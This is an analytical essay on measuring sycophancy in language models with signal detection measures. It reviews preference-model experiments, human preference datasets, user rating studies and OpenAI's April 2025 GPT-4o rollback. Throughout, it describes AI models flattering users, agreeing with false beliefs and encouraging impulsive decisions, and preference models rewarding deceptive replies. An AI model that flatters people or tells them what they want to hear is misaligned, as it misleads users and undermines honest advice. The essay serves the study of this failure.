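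In a further experiment, the original preference model picked from 4,096 replies by a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because some sets contained no truthful reply. This result can happen even if the preference model favours the truthful reply in most individual comparisons, because one unusually high-scoring deceptive reply among thousands is enough to beat the few truthful ones.

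The same paper did include true beliefs when it tested the assistants themselves. In some prompts the user suggested the right answer to a question, and in others a wrong one. The wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by up to 27%. *GeoContext* (2026) goes further and calculates d′ and c for models that check true and false claims about where a photograph was taken. It also varies how far the false location is from the real one. A sycophancy test could likewise measure difficulty by having users state a date or a distance that is wrong by a known amount, instead of relying on another model's confidence.

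### Agreement with truthfulness held fixed

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed choices that people had already made between 15,000 pairs of replies in the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or a better match for the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal.

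A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though sounding authoritative mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. On held-out data, the regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data, so the features captured much of what was predictable.

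When GPT-4 rated two replies as equally truthful, people still tended to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs. This is more direct evidence of a preference for agreement than the test with misconceptions.

The regression, with weight *a* on agreement and *t* on truthfulness, resembles a signal detection model. If the user's belief is true, the agreeing reply is also the more truthful one, and the log-odds of choosing it are *a* + *t*. If the belief is false, the log-odds are *a* − *t*. The difference between the two, 2*t*, plays the role of d′, and their midpoint, *a*, plays the role of −c. With invented weights of 0.2 each, either feature alone would raise a 50% chance to 55%, and H would be 60% and F 50%.

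Putting the published weights into these formulas would still not give the raters' d′. GPT-4's opinion of which reply was more truthful is not a gold standard. People also detect mistakes partly through other features in the regression, such as logic and supporting evidence. Holding those features equal removes much of the information raters use to tell right answers from wrong ones, so *t* measures only part of their sensitivity. The formulas also assume that agreement is equally attractive whether the user is right or wrong, which a mirror condition would test.

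GPT-4's errors could distort the agreement weight as well. If users' beliefs are mostly true, a reply that agrees with them is more likely to be correct. Where GPT-4 missed a difference in accuracy, the regression may have attributed some of the effect of accuracy to agreement.

### Real preferences, sorted by whether the user was right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to providing both rates for people. The team, at Meta, used three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on replies to their own messages. In hh-rlhf, paid workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, and the researchers converted those choices into pairs.

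Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to label whether the user's claims were valid and how each reply treated them. It flagged "inappropriate agreement" when a reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and "inappropriate pushback" when a reply strongly challenged a valid one. Preferred replies were only slightly more likely to be flagged for inappropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred reply was flagged in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected reply in 8.8%. They argue that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

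A small difference offers little reassurance because raters who could recognise the mistakes should have preferred the other reply in most of these pairs. With a d′ of 1.5 and no lean, they would have chosen the wrongly agreeing reply only 23% of the time, and the difference in Chatbot Arena would have been about −11 points instead of +2.

The two flags allow a rough estimate of H and F. Take only the pairs in which exactly one reply was flagged. Among those with inappropriate pushback, H is the share in which people chose the reply without it. Among those with inappropriate agreement, F is the share in which people chose the reply that wrongly agreed. All the figures in this table are new estimates:

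| Preference data | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot Arena** | 74% | 55% | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| **hh-rlhf** | 59% | 58% | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| **Community Alignment** | 61% | 50% | 0.26 | −0.14 |

By these estimates, people leaned towards agreement in all three collections and were not good at telling warranted from unwarranted agreement. The lean was strongest in Chatbot Arena, where voters judged replies to their own claims. The standard errors for d′ are small, roughly 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the collection and on how independent choices from the same set of four replies are assumed to be.

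The labels are a bigger problem. When other models repeated the labelling for Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf, their labels for inappropriate agreement were only moderately consistent, and the main model flagged 42% of replies while the others flagged 31% and 32%. Random labelling errors pull H and F towards 50% and make both d′ and c look smaller than they are. If the labelling model mistakes a valid claim for an invalid one, some hits become false alarms, which lowers d′ further. The near-zero d′ for hh-rlhf therefore does not prove that those workers could not discriminate.

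This is also not a true mirror condition, because the pairs with valid and invalid claims came from different conversations and nobody matched them for difficulty or writing quality. A reply that doesn't push back may be neutral rather than agreeing. People also chose the reply they preferred, which might not be the one they believed.

The preference for agreement also depended on how the user behaved. In Chatbot Arena, when the claims were valid and the user seemed hostile to disagreement, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which the rejected reply was more agreeable by 21.8 percentage points. The margin was 13.4 points when the user was open to disagreement. The other two collections had the same pattern for valid claims, which suggests a preference for agreement that varies with the person. For claims about private experiences that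 nobody could check, the pattern appeared only in Chatbot Arena.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrates what happens when a company has only the approval rate to judge by. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results.

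OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn model had flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

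The trial had no gold standard for whether the replies were good, so correctness, H and F were all unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a model's replies are correct and that users approve 85% of those and 50% of the wrong ones, or 78% overall. If an update raises overall approval to 82%, the reason could be that correctness has risen to about 91%, that users now approve 90% of correct replies, or that they now approve 70% of wrong ones. The first would be a real improvement and the last a serious problem, but counting approvals can't distinguish between the three. The example also assumes that users approve replies because they judge them correct, when a thumbs-up may only mean that the user enjoyed the reply.

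OpenAI has not published the size of the change in approval. Independent reviewers could have graded a random sample of replies from both versions, including replies to users who were right and users who were wrong. Comparing those grades with the users' clicks would have given H and F for each version.

### Later ratings of flattering answers

Several studies have evaluated how people perceive sycophancy, although Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy did not. Many participants in these studies liked being agreed with.

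*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with imagined situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which people also rated sycophantic models as less biased. These results don't show how people would have rated a reply that wrongly sided against them. Marking down every challenge, fair or unfair, would show a lean towards agreement, whereas accepting sound challenges and rejecting unsound ones would show that people can tell them apart, in which case the problem may be how persuasive the flattery was.

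Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version higher than the one with no special instructions.

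The title's "gap" compares approval on one set of tasks with accuracy on another. The accuracy figures come from TruthfulQA, where a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants instead rated policy conversations, which had no agreed right answer, and feedback on emails, whose accuracy nobody measured, so H and F are both missing. Participants may have disliked accurate criticism, or criticism that was unhelpful or badly put.

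The TruthfulQA test is also one-sided. The simulated user argued for a wrong or alternative answer, and never tried to correct a model that had started with a mistake. A model that never changed its answer would therefore keep all its correct answers and do well. The test doesn't measure how often each version changed its answer when the user was right.

Some people also react against flattery once they notice it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), several participants enjoyed the compliments, but others compared an always-agreeable assistant to a "yes man" and trusted it less. Ten complained that it repeated their views without adding good arguments. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, about conflicts at work and in private life. Neutral or affirming replies got higher ratings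 than critical or openly sycophantic ones.

A simple preference for more agreement does not easily explain that fall, but the fall may show only that people recognise an exaggerated tone. To test whether they also recognise unwarranted agreement, the researchers would have to vary whether the person in the conflict was in the right. An affirming reply would then be correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half, with the same tone in both.
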